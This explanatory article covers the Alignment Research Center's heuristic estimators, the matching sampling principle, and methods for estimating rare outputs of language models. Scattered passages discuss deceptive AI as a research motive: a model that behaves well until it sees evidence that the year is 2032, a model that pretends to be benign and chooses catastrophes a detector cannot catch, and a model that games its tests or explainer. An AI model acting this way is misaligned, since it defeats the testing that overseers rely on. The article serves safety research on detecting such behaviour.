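# Random sampling as the benchmark for the Alignment Research Center's heuristic estimators

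## What is a heuristic estimator, and why compare it with random sampling?

A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes a precisely defined quantity and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value without needing a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed the idea in 2022 and hopes to apply it to neural networks. An algorithm would estimate a network's average behaviour by examining its structure. Since 2025 ARC has compared such algorithms with random sampling, the ordinary method, which runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and averages the outputs. An algorithm meets the standard if its guess is at least as accurate for the same amount of computing.

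### Averages, samples and errors

The expected value of a quantity is its average over all possible inputs, weighted by their probability. If all inputs are equally likely and a network returns 1 on an eighth of them and 0 on the rest, its expected output is 1/8. Computing such an average exactly is usually infeasible, since even a function of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Random sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, estimates the average by drawing N inputs at random, running the function on each and averaging the outputs.

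How far off that average will be depends on the variance, which is the average squared distance between a single output and the expected value. Call it σ². The sample average is right on average, so its mean squared error (the average squared difference between estimate and truth) is simply its own variance. Variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of N outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves

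mean squared error of N samples = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N.

Cutting the typical error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many samples. Sampling converges slowly, but it is hard to beat because the formula holds however large or complicated the network is. ARC usually sets a tolerance ε first and allows sampling 1/ε² samples, which gives a mean squared error of ε²σ². *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the baseline for ARC's newest algorithms.

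### Guessing from structure

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced heuristic estimators by analogy with a proof checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and it gives no verdict on the statement until it receives a valid proof. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and it always returns a number, even if the set is empty. Further arguments can change that number.

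The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* (2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Someone who has computed none of these roots should guess 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. An argument showing that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90.

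In less trivial cases, a heuristic estimator relies mostly on a rule that Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. Given estimates of E[X] and E[Y], the expected values of two quantities, and no information about how the quantities are related, the estimator uses E[X]E[Y] as its estimate of the expected value of their product. It revises that estimate if someone later points out a relationship between them.

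Number theorists already reason this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The two events are in fact linked. For example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for all the known links raises the estimate by about 30%. But the same presumption of independence, applied to x and x + 1, predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbours is even. The presumption therefore gives a starting estimate, and its reliability depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for links.

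### A circuit with a shared input

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a post by the ARC researcher Eric Neyman, contains a circuit small enough to check by hand:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, so its true expected output is 1/8.

The simplest algorithm that Christiano and colleagues describe presumes independence at every gate. Here, each input gets probability 1/2. At an AND gate the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the two incoming values, so each inner gate gets 1/4 and the outer gate gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is half the true value.

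The guess of 1/16 has a squared error of (1/8 − 1/16)² = 1/256. A single random run of the circuit returns 1 with probability 1/8, so its variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, and the average of N runs has a mean squared error of 7/(64N). The two errors are equal at N = 28. One sweep through the gates takes about as much computation as one run, but is as accurate as 28 runs, even though its answer is off by a factor of two. From the 29th run onwards, sampling is more accurate and keeps improving, while the gate-by-gate guess stays at 1/16 however much computing time is available. To keep up with sampling for any amount of computing time, an estimator needs a way to use additional time to improve its accuracy.

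Here the way is obvious. Write X for the gate (x₁ AND x₂) and Y for the gate (x₂ AND x₃). The exact formula for the product is

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. Presuming independence amounts to setting the covariance to zero. Once someone notices that x₂ feeds both gates, the covariance follows from the wiring: it equals E[x₁] × E[x₃] × Var(x₂), or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding this to the old estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is exact, and nobody has run the circuit at all. (Cumulant propagation, the method that Wu and colleagues use on neural networks, extends this kind of bookkeeping to interactions among three or more variables.)

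Real circuits have far too many such links to track them all, so Christiano and colleagues let their estimator take "advice" about which correlations matter. ARC now calls this advice an explanation and writes it π. It is a formal object for an algorithm to read. It may be as large as the network itself, and ARC does not expect people to understand it.

### What 1,000 samples leave out

Christiano and colleagues discussed sampling in 2022 as the obvious alternative to their approach, and claimed that their approach has two advantages. The first is that it is faster when the probability is tiny. Sampling needs about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a circuit that outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one that does so with probability 2⁻⁵¹², whereas for many circuits a heuristic argument can distinguish the two in exponentially less time. They also think that analysing a circuit's structure reveals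 something about why the probability has its value, though they concede that they cannot state this second claim precisely.

They also concede that if 1,000 random inputs all produce a 1, this is strong evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1. They find it much more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because "there is no way we could have overlooked a key consideration". A heuristic argument could overlook the shared x₂, for example. But the samples don't explain why the circuit outputs 1. Sampling a cryptographically scrambled copy of the circuit, whose workings nobody can follow, would give the same 1,000 results and exactly as much information.

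ARC's definition of a heuristic estimator is broad enough to include sampling, so ARC also defined a narrower class, which it first called deductive and now calls mechanistic. Adding up a function over 2²⁵⁶ inputs shows most clearly how this class differs from inductive estimation. If one computed value is 1 higher than expected, a deductive estimate of the total should rise by exactly 1, since that value is one term of the sum. Inductive estimation also uses the value as evidence about all the other terms. After 1,000 random inputs that each give 7, it puts the total near 7 × 2²⁵⁶.

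Neyman illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function of n-bit inputs for which the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. If an estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for large n, because it has no structural reason to extend those results to untested inputs. ARC believes that if the function always returns 1, some short explanation of that fact exists, but the estimator should not return 1 until it has been given one.

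This discards good evidence that would help get the number right. Christiano and colleagues do not recommend it as a complete way of reasoning, and they expect realistic reasoning to combine deduction with induction. They isolate the deductive part because they think it is simpler, because researchers have done less to formalise it, and because they want to know why machine-learning systems behave as they do.

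An estimator can avoid random numbers and still be inductive, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* explains. Take a fixed, complicated function f whose outputs look random, run the circuit on f(0), f(1), and so on up to f(k), and average the results. This procedure is deterministic, and computer scientists strongly believe that for suitable choices of f it converges to the right answer on every circuit. But we learn no more about the circuit from it than from random draws, because it still relies on the inductive step from tried inputs to untried ones. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs does count as deductive, but it is a very bad explanation, with as many unexplained coincidences as there are inputs.

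ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the programme, Hilton (2025) said that ARC can classify most algorithms with some confidence by asking whether they ever generalise from one case to another without finding the reason, but cannot yet write the test down so that others could apply it. Outsiders can check whether an algorithm is as accurate as sampling, but they depend partly on ARC's judgement about whether it is mechanistic.

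### Catastrophes too rare to sample

The practical motive is a training scheme that Neyman sets out in *Competing with sampling*. Let M be an AI model, and let C be a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of language models that investigates each of M's outputs and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The expected value of C(M(x)) over inputs x is then the probability of catastrophe. One optimisation process adjusts the distribution of inputs to maximise this probability, while another adjusts M to minimise it. Neyman sees two main problems with the scheme. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, which ARC has a separate plan to address, and the scheme also requires a way to compute the probability of catastrophe.

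For a rare event with probability p, such as a catastrophe, one sample has a variance of about p, so the typical error of an estimate from N samples is about √(p/N). This error is smaller than p only when N exceeds 1/p. With fewer samples, the most likely result is no catastrophes, which is also what a perfectly safe model would produce. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) calls sampling "essentially useless" for probabilities well below 1/N.

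Hilton argues that an event too rare to show up in a billion test runs still matters because it may become much more common once the inputs change. His example is a model that privately checks whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves well as long as the answer is no. To trigger the bad behaviour in testing, testers would have to forge documents from 2032 that the model accepts as genuine. With a good estimator, it might be enough to specify a distribution of documents, with the president's name and other details randomised, that very occasionally produces a convincing one.

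The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the estimate need not be precise. A model that only pretends to be benign will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, and even a very small rate of such mistakes would be far above the rate at which a benign model causes a catastrophe by accident. This argument requires a detector with some chance of recognising the catastrophe; the same post grants that a deceptive model could pass as benign by choosing actions the detector can never catch.

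Neyman gives an example of the possible gain. Suppose we learn from studying C that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once, and from studying M and the inputs that the conditions are independent. If each has probability one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the whole system would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million.

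Those 3 million runs are themselves random samples, so the only deductive steps in the example are splitting the event into three conditions and multiplying their probabilities. Neyman notes that understanding the structure of the three conditions could reduce the computation further. The enormous saving also depends on judging correctly that the conditions are independent. If a single cause set off all three, as x₂ feeds both inner gates of the circuit, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million ordinary samples of the whole system would very probably have revealed the error.

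### The standards that came before

None of this required sampling to be the yardstick, and at first it was not. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues judged an estimator by whether its guesses fitted together sensibly. They listed six coherence properties, and knew of no estimator that had them all:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y (linearity).
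- Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it (respect for proofs).
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments leaves it unchanged too.
- If no argument links X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The conditions about irrelevant arguments and about independence were informal even then, and none of the conditions specifies how close an estimate should be to the truth. Christiano and colleagues considered requiring every new argument to improve the estimate, but decided against it because a valid argument can make an estimate worse by bad luck. For example, if A, B and C are each +1 or −1, a proof that A = 1 moves the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1. This is the wrong direction if B and C are both −1, since the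 sum is then −1.

In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman pursued linearity with an estimation algorithm for circuits. The algorithm gathers linear constraints on the probabilities of related circuits and doesn't consider which circuit it has to estimate until its last step, so that its estimates for different circuits agree with one another. But some estimators that satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs still behave unreasonably, as ARC's *Research update* acknowledges.

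That update describes ARC's attempt at something stronger, a family of "accuracy" properties. The idea was that an estimator's errors should not be predictable. Take a distribution over quantities Y, let G(Y) be the estimate of Y, and let X be some predictor, such as a cruder estimate of Y. Accuracy with respect to X requires

E[(Y − G(Y)) × X] = 0.

If this condition fails, adding some multiple of X to the estimate would improve it. Unlike the coherence properties, this condition compares the estimates with the true values.

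ARC rejected it after trying it on two problems. The first was to estimate the expected product of many correlated normal variables. Linear regression is the natural way to combine two partial estimates while staying accurate with respect to both, but ARC showed that a fast method of computing the regression coefficients would solve 3SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. The second was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant without its minus signs. Regression can yield a negative estimate of the permanent for a matrix with no negative entries. A more sensible estimate exists for such matrices, but it fails the accuracy conditions on every natural distribution.

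ARC had also tried to score explanations by "bits of surprise", roughly how much of a coincidence a fact still seems after the explanation. Hilton recalled some progress, but said it was always confusing to establish why any particular formal requirement was necessary. According to Neyman, throughout this period ARC "had no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress" or to call a method "good enough".

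Random sampling provides a concrete benchmark. Anyone can run a heuristic estimator and sampling on the same network with the same amount of compute and compare their squared errors, or try to prove which error will be smaller. ARC wrote in a 2026 post that it found the details that made cumulant propagation accurate only because it had refocused its research on outperforming sampling. The conjecture behind the benchmark, called the matching sampling principle, is that with a suitable explanation, some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling using the same compute.

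## What does the matching sampling principle claim, and is the argument for it sound?

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* arrives at the principle by way of a first attempt that fails. Let M be an architecture, such as a neural network of a given design, and let θ be its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An estimator G receives θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and returns a guess at the network's average output over random inputs x. In the first attempt, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for all ε:

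1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²). Time(M) is the time one run of the network takes, and O(...) means "up to a constant factor", so G gets about as long as sampling needs for 1/ε² runs.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the mean squared error of those 1/ε² samples.
3. G is mechanistic.

The explanation π also has to be short, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. ARC wants to learn π while the network trains, so π must not take much longer to process than the network. Neyman also argues on philosophical grounds that an object with far more structure than its size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

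This version is worthless as it stands, because π can simply contain the answer. If the average output is 0.4217, then π can be the string "0.4217" and G can print it. Neyman's repair is to split the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. One fixes π first and then draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average over x for that particular c. The accuracy requirement becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

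The left side is G's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the squared error that 1/ε² samples would achieve, averaged in the same way. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ different answers, too many for a short π to list. With ten bits there are only 1,024, which would fit easily into the explanation of a large network, so the repair works only when there are many contexts. G has to be accurate only on average over contexts, because a context could encode an arbitrary program, which an explanation written before c is known could hardly explain.

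### Who supplies the explanation?

ARC uses the principle in three versions, which differ in how much help the estimator gets.

The random-instance version uses no explanation. The context c contains all the network's weights, drawn at random, and G must match sampling on average over such networks. Random weights contain no learned structure, so there should be little to explain. ARC's finished algorithms mostly address this version.

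The worst-case version, which Neyman calls the mainline one, covers every θ, including parameters chosen to make estimation as hard as possible. To compensate, G is given the best short explanation that exists, whether or not anyone can find it, so even a proof of this version would not give engineers a method they could run.

The "train and explain" version is meant to fix that. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s (the initial weights and the random choices of training data) into parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces π, taking at most a constant factor longer than T. The error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total computing time doubles, which Neyman considers "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Removing all limits on computing time recovers the worst-case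 version, since T can then search for the worst θ and E for the most helpful π.

The principle makes its strongest claim when the architecture is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. θ is then a program, which ARC stops after a million steps, and under the principle one estimator can handle every program if it is given an explanation of that program. This case includes all the others, because any network can be rewritten as a program that is longer by only a constant amount.

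In the random-instance version of this case, G receives a random program and no explanation, so it would have to search for the program's structure by itself. Every program of the given length has some chance of being drawn, so the average error can shrink to zero only if G eventually gets every one of them right, however intricate. Neyman calls this "arguably bold", which seems fair.

### Why a large gap should have a cause

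Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, a gate-by-gate estimate gives an average output of 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically lie within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 0.5, so chance does not explain a gap of 0.01. Sampling detects the gap after about 10,000 runs without identifying its cause, but a mechanistic estimator has to account for the cause.

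Neyman considers two possibilities. In the first, different gates reuse the same inputs, as in the small circuit with the shared x₂. π can include this fact, and G uses it to correct its estimate without running the circuit. In the second, only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 possible settings happen to give a 1, which would be unremarkable for 1,024 coin flips. π includes the fact that only ten bits matter but omits the 49%, which has no explanation. G computes that figure by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings.

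The average of K coin flips typically misses one half by 1/(2√K), so a gap of size δ can be luck only if K is no more than roughly 1/δ². Sampling also needs roughly 1/δ² runs to detect a gap of size δ. So a compute budget large enough for sampling to detect a lucky gap is also large enough for G to check the cases that produced it. A gap too large to be luck needs a structural cause, and ARC is betting that π can describe that cause.

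What if the budget runs out halfway? Let G have time for 512 runs. It checks 512 of the 1,024 settings and guesses one half for each of the others. Each unchecked output has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of G's error is

512 × (1/4) / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012.

For 512 independent samples it is (1/4)/512 ≈ 0.00049, four times as much. Half of this advantage comes from never checking the same setting twice, and half from not extrapolating. When a random sample happens to contain too many 1s, extrapolating from it also raises the estimate for the unseen outputs, which here don't share that excess.

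The two methods' error variances are also closest at this budget. If G checks m of K settings, its error variance is m(K − m)/K² times that of sampling, so it is at most a quarter as large. With 100 runs the ratio is about 9%, and with 1,024 runs G is exact while sampling still has some error. G would also have a large advantage with no runs if all 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were structureless, because it could estimate one half and be off by about 10⁻¹⁵.

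A factor of four matters little here, because the principle ignores constant factors in running time and a little extra bookkeeping per run would cancel the advantage. Neyman expects many problems to have a range of budgets like this, in which the budget is comparable to the amount of unexplainable randomness and even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore asks only for matching in general. It thinks trained networks should be different, because so much of their behaviour comes from structure that an explanation could describe.

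The premise that large gaps have causes is old. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) credits the mathematician Timothy Gowers with the name "no coincidence principle" and argues that most working mathematicians and physicists believe some form of it. When simulated billiard balls collect on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time, people eventually work out why in essentially every case. This record is good evidence that explanations exist, but much weaker evidence that they fit within the length of θ, and nobody has explained anything as complicated as a large language model.

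### Objections, and what ARC says to them

The principle would be trivially true without its third requirement, that the estimator be mechanistic, because random sampling meets the other two on average. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still relies on judgement to decide what counts as mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Michael Winer, extends the rule against generalising without a reason to a network's parts. The estimator may not conclude that two neurons are correlated in general just because they are correlated on 100 samples.

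Winer applies the rule to whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to −40. Sampling divides this total by 1,000 and returns −0.04. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the scores are balanced and uncorrelated divides it by 2³⁰ and returns almost exactly zero. If the scores behave like coin flips, the true average is about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic answer is about a thousand times closer. Both methods examine numbers chosen at random. Winer allows this in a mechanistic estimator so long as it doesn't generalise from what it finds.

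The principle also can't be refuted without a definition of "mechanistic estimator", because a refutation would have to show that, for some problem, no such estimator can match sampling.

A more practical worry is that good explanations exist but are too hard to find. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he calls it a "much riskier bet" that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it in the first place, and he puts the chance of that at less than 50-50. One commenter on his post called the plan a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The reply was that the plan might well fail but has little to do with P = NP. The "train and explain" version at least avoids the hardest form of the search, because E tracks the structure as it is built and need not reconstruct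 it afterwards.

An explanation can be short and still be of little use. The board-game program AlphaZero learned entirely from playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network. But recovering the network from that description means training it again. Winer guesses that useful advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

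Cryptography gives a much stronger reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that, as Winer describes it, no efficient observer can learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. Sampling works as well on a scrambled program as on any other, but structural analysis fails. This rules out any general method for extracting explanations from finished weights, though it doesn't refute the worst-case version, because π could contain the unscrambled original. ARC's answer is to record each piece of structure as training adds it. If that is right, someone who receives only a network's finished weights may be unable to use ARC's method at all.

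Neyman thinks G should not need to be able to check the claims in π. He gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many candidate networks and keeps one whose average output is extreme by luck. An explaining algorithm with access to the search can identify the network as a fluke but has no short proof of this, so G has to accept the claim without one. As Neyman acknowledges, this fits a little awkwardly with the idea that π describes structure and leaves luck to G. His refined rule is that π may report luck that the training process selected for. The most extreme of 2ᵏ random functions has a squared deviation about k times the typical one. If proof were required, G would therefore need roughly |θ| times as much running time as sampling, where |θ| is the length of the parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, that is at least a billion times as much.

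ARC accepts unverified explanations because its guarantee is an average over training runs, and a proof that E is reliable on average would cover the explanations E produces. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on E, which matters if E is itself learned. Another commenter asked Christiano why a model that games its tests would not also learn to game its explainer. He answered that a behavioural test cannot distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one that acts identically in training, while a mechanistic test could penalise the reasoning behind the behaviour. ARC would still have to check that its algorithm stays reliable when a model is trying to score well.

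The most detailed criticism by a named author comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, pointed out that some regularities have no explanation inside a network. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and an explainer has to accept this as a brute fact about the world. Matolcsi asked what would then prevent the explainer from also accepting "this model always behaves nicely when we ask it to", even though that behaviour could be deceptive. ARC took the criticism seriously. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended Matolcsi's posts, and an ARC researcher conceded in the comments that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem.

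Matolcsi wrote before ARC had published the principle, and in 2026 Christiano replied under Matolcsi's post that ARC's answer had changed. ARC used to expect that even some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, would count as brute regularities. It now holds that everything about a purely computational system needs explaining, and that unstructured detail belongs in G's computing budget, like the 1,024 outputs above. Brute facts enter only with real-world data, where ARC would prefer the simplest ones available, such as "Obama follows Barack" rather than "this model behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model. This deals with chess engines and random circuits, but for language models it is still a plan. Christiano says that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation will take real work.

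The principle also guarantees less than ARC wants from it. An estimator could satisfy it by doing exactly as well as sampling on every network, trained ones included, and still be useless for rare catastrophes. Neyman hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do much better than sampling on trained networks. This hope is reasonable, since an estimator that copes with worst-case parameters must already be good at using structure, but no theorem supports it. Constant factors could also cancel out a theoretical gain. Neyman says that one algorithm ARC is developing for two-layer networks may be slower than sampling in practice because it is so complex.

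### A stronger conjecture, and a definition of interpretability

Statisticians have better methods than ordinary sampling, and ARC wants to compete with those too. Hilton said in his 2025 talk that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require beating any sampling method. In Christiano's broader 2026 version, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computing than the best empirical method does, for all problems.

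The stronger claim nearly follows from the original principle for sampling methods that are right on average. We can treat any such method, however sophisticated, as the architecture M, with its random choices as the input x. Its average output is the quantity we want, and its variance is its mean squared error. With ε = 1, the principle then implies that some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate in about the same time. This argument is incomplete because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, and so perhaps for each budget. It also does not cover empirical methods with a systematic bias, though Christiano's wording seems to include them.

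In his chess example, ARC should be able to use explanations of two chess programs to predict how often one beats the other from a given position, with strictly less computation than playing the games out. It should also be able to predict that losing its queen makes a program, say, 96.2% less likely to win. A correct explanation includes whatever makes trying to win effective, so the estimator would predict a lower chance of winning in games where a program had stopped trying, though it would never report that the program had stopped. This compares the estimator with playing games, which is ordinary sampling, so even success at chess would leave the stronger conjecture open.

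Hilton also uses the principle to suggest a definition of "explanation" for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in the field don't agree on what an explanation is, and some define it in terms of causal diagrams. Under Hilton's definition, an explanation is any advice that lets a mechanistic estimator match sampling. Researchers could then score explanations by how accurate the resulting estimates are on chosen input distributions. Hilton admits that this isn't the only way to judge an explanation, and the definition is vague because "mechanistic" is vague. Still, it gives researchers a test that an explanation can't pass just by sounding plausible.

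### The principle in ARC's 2026 plan

In the four-step pipeline Winer describes, ARC would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the model, convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator, use the estimator to calculate something like the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to make that number small. The matching sampling principle supplies the estimator, which is by far the most developed part of the pipeline. Winer says ARC can divide this work among academics, with each taking a kind of function they already know well.

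The rest of the agenda is much less advanced. Winer writes that good toy examples of turning structure into advice would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data. Its current idea is to learn the data's distribution from samples while analysing the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to fool us, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so. Winer considers the question of what the model should be aligned to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC has mostly set aside an optional fifth component, which would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, and Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work.

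Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, regards the plan as a backup. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks the technical approach is now specific enough that, if it is going to fail, ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.

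## Do methods that beat sampling on language models show that the benchmark is a good one?

Methods that beat sampling on language models are weak evidence that the benchmark is a good one. For rare events, random sampling with a feasible number of samples nearly always gives an estimate of zero, so a method can beat it and still be of little use. ARC ran its language-model experiments in 2024, a year before it made random sampling its benchmark. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four methods, all of which beat a stand-in for random sampling. The two most accurate were more sophisticated kinds of sampling.

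### Four ways to estimate a rare output

A language model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In these experiments the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular target token on input strings drawn from a given distribution.

Wu and Hilton used small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal digits, in which the tokens at different positions are independent. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and chose 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs.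 The measured probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² runs, which gives a typical error of 48%.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target common and weight each hit by p(x)/q(x), the input's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when the input contains a certain word, which has probability one in a million. If q makes that word appear half the time, each hit counts for 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half the draws are hits, so the average over all draws is about 10⁻⁶, the correct probability.

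Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) builds q one position at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. ITGIS misses interactions between tokens, such as when the target's logit is high only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) can capture them because it scores whole inputs. It can't sample directly from the resulting distribution, so it takes a random walk through input space, changing one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps of this walk from an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts.

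Both methods have to find inputs that trigger the target, and they return zero if they find none. Hilton described another danger in his 2025 talk. If q concentrates on a tiny subset of the triggering inputs, the occasional hit elsewhere gets a very large weight and the estimate becomes erratic.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, and they can return a positive estimate even when the model outputs the target on none of the sampled inputs. The simpler one, Gaussian logit difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on random inputs, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and uses it to estimate the probability that the gap is zero or less.

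Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) came out of a failed attempt to model all the logits as normally distributed, which fitted the bulk of the data but not the tails. It works as follows:

1. Run n random inputs and record the model's activations, the vector of internal values just before the final linear step that produces the logits.
2. Change coordinates so that the components of these vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Statisticians call this whitening.
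3. Find the shortest vector in the new coordinates that would make the model output the target, and call its direction d.
4. Split each recorded vector into a, the part along d, and b, everything else.
5. Pair every a with every b, which gives n² synthetic vectors, and return the fraction that would produce the target.

The running time of the last step grows only slightly faster than n, although 2¹⁶ real samples yield 2³² synthetic ones. For a fixed b, the target has the highest logit exactly when the length of a lies in a certain interval. Once the algorithm has sorted the a's by length, it can count how many fall in that interval without checking them one by one.

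QLD helps most when the target requires two unlikely things to happen at once. If a and b are each large enough on one input in 10,000, then 65,536 samples will contain six or seven cases of each, but probably none where both are large enough together. QLD pairs every sampled a with every sampled b, which gives an estimate near 10⁻⁸.

This applies the presumption of independence to two parts of a vector, but whitening does not guarantee that the parts are independent. For example, if a and b are single numbers and the samples are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), then a and b are uncorrelated but never both large. If the target requires a + b to be at least 5, none of the four samples qualifies, but one of the 16 pairings does, namely (3, 3). QLD would return 1/16 even if the true probability were zero, and more samples of the same kind would not correct the error.

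QLD is also not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it estimates the distributions of a and b from samples and deduces only what happens when they combine. So none of the four methods tests the matching sampling principle directly.

### What counts as beating sampling?

ARC states the principle in terms of squared error, which is a poor measure for rare events. If an event has probability p = 10⁻⁹ and we draw N = 65,536 samples, the mean squared error of sampling is about p/N, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. An estimator that outputs zero for every network has a squared error of p² = 10⁻¹⁸, about 15,000 times smaller.

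Sampling's mean squared error is 1/(pN) times that of always guessing zero, so guessing zero is more accurate whenever the expected number of hits is below one. This is true across the whole range that Wu and Hilton tested. At p = 10⁻⁹, sampling returns zero about 14,999 times out of 15,000. The remaining time it returns 1/65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high and accounts for nearly all of its squared error.

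Zero can be a sensible answer in other settings. In the comments under *ARC progress update*, Neyman's post on the principle, an ARC affiliate discussed networks whose gradients explode. The average output of these networks is exponentially small, so answering zero beats sampling until sampling uses an exponentially large amount of compute. But an answer of zero is useless for estimating the probability of a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion runs.

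Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate g:

p/g − ln(p/g) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, a tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4, and a tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, which rules out always answering zero but makes it impossible to score importance sampling whenever it finds no trigger. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

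The fit turns an estimate of zero into b, a reasonable positive guess. A method that returns zero for every token therefore guesses the same constant every time, and Wu and Hilton used the best such constant to represent naive sampling. This slightly understates how well sampling does on the most common targets, because at p = 10⁻⁵ nearly half of all sets of 65,536 runs would contain at least one hit.

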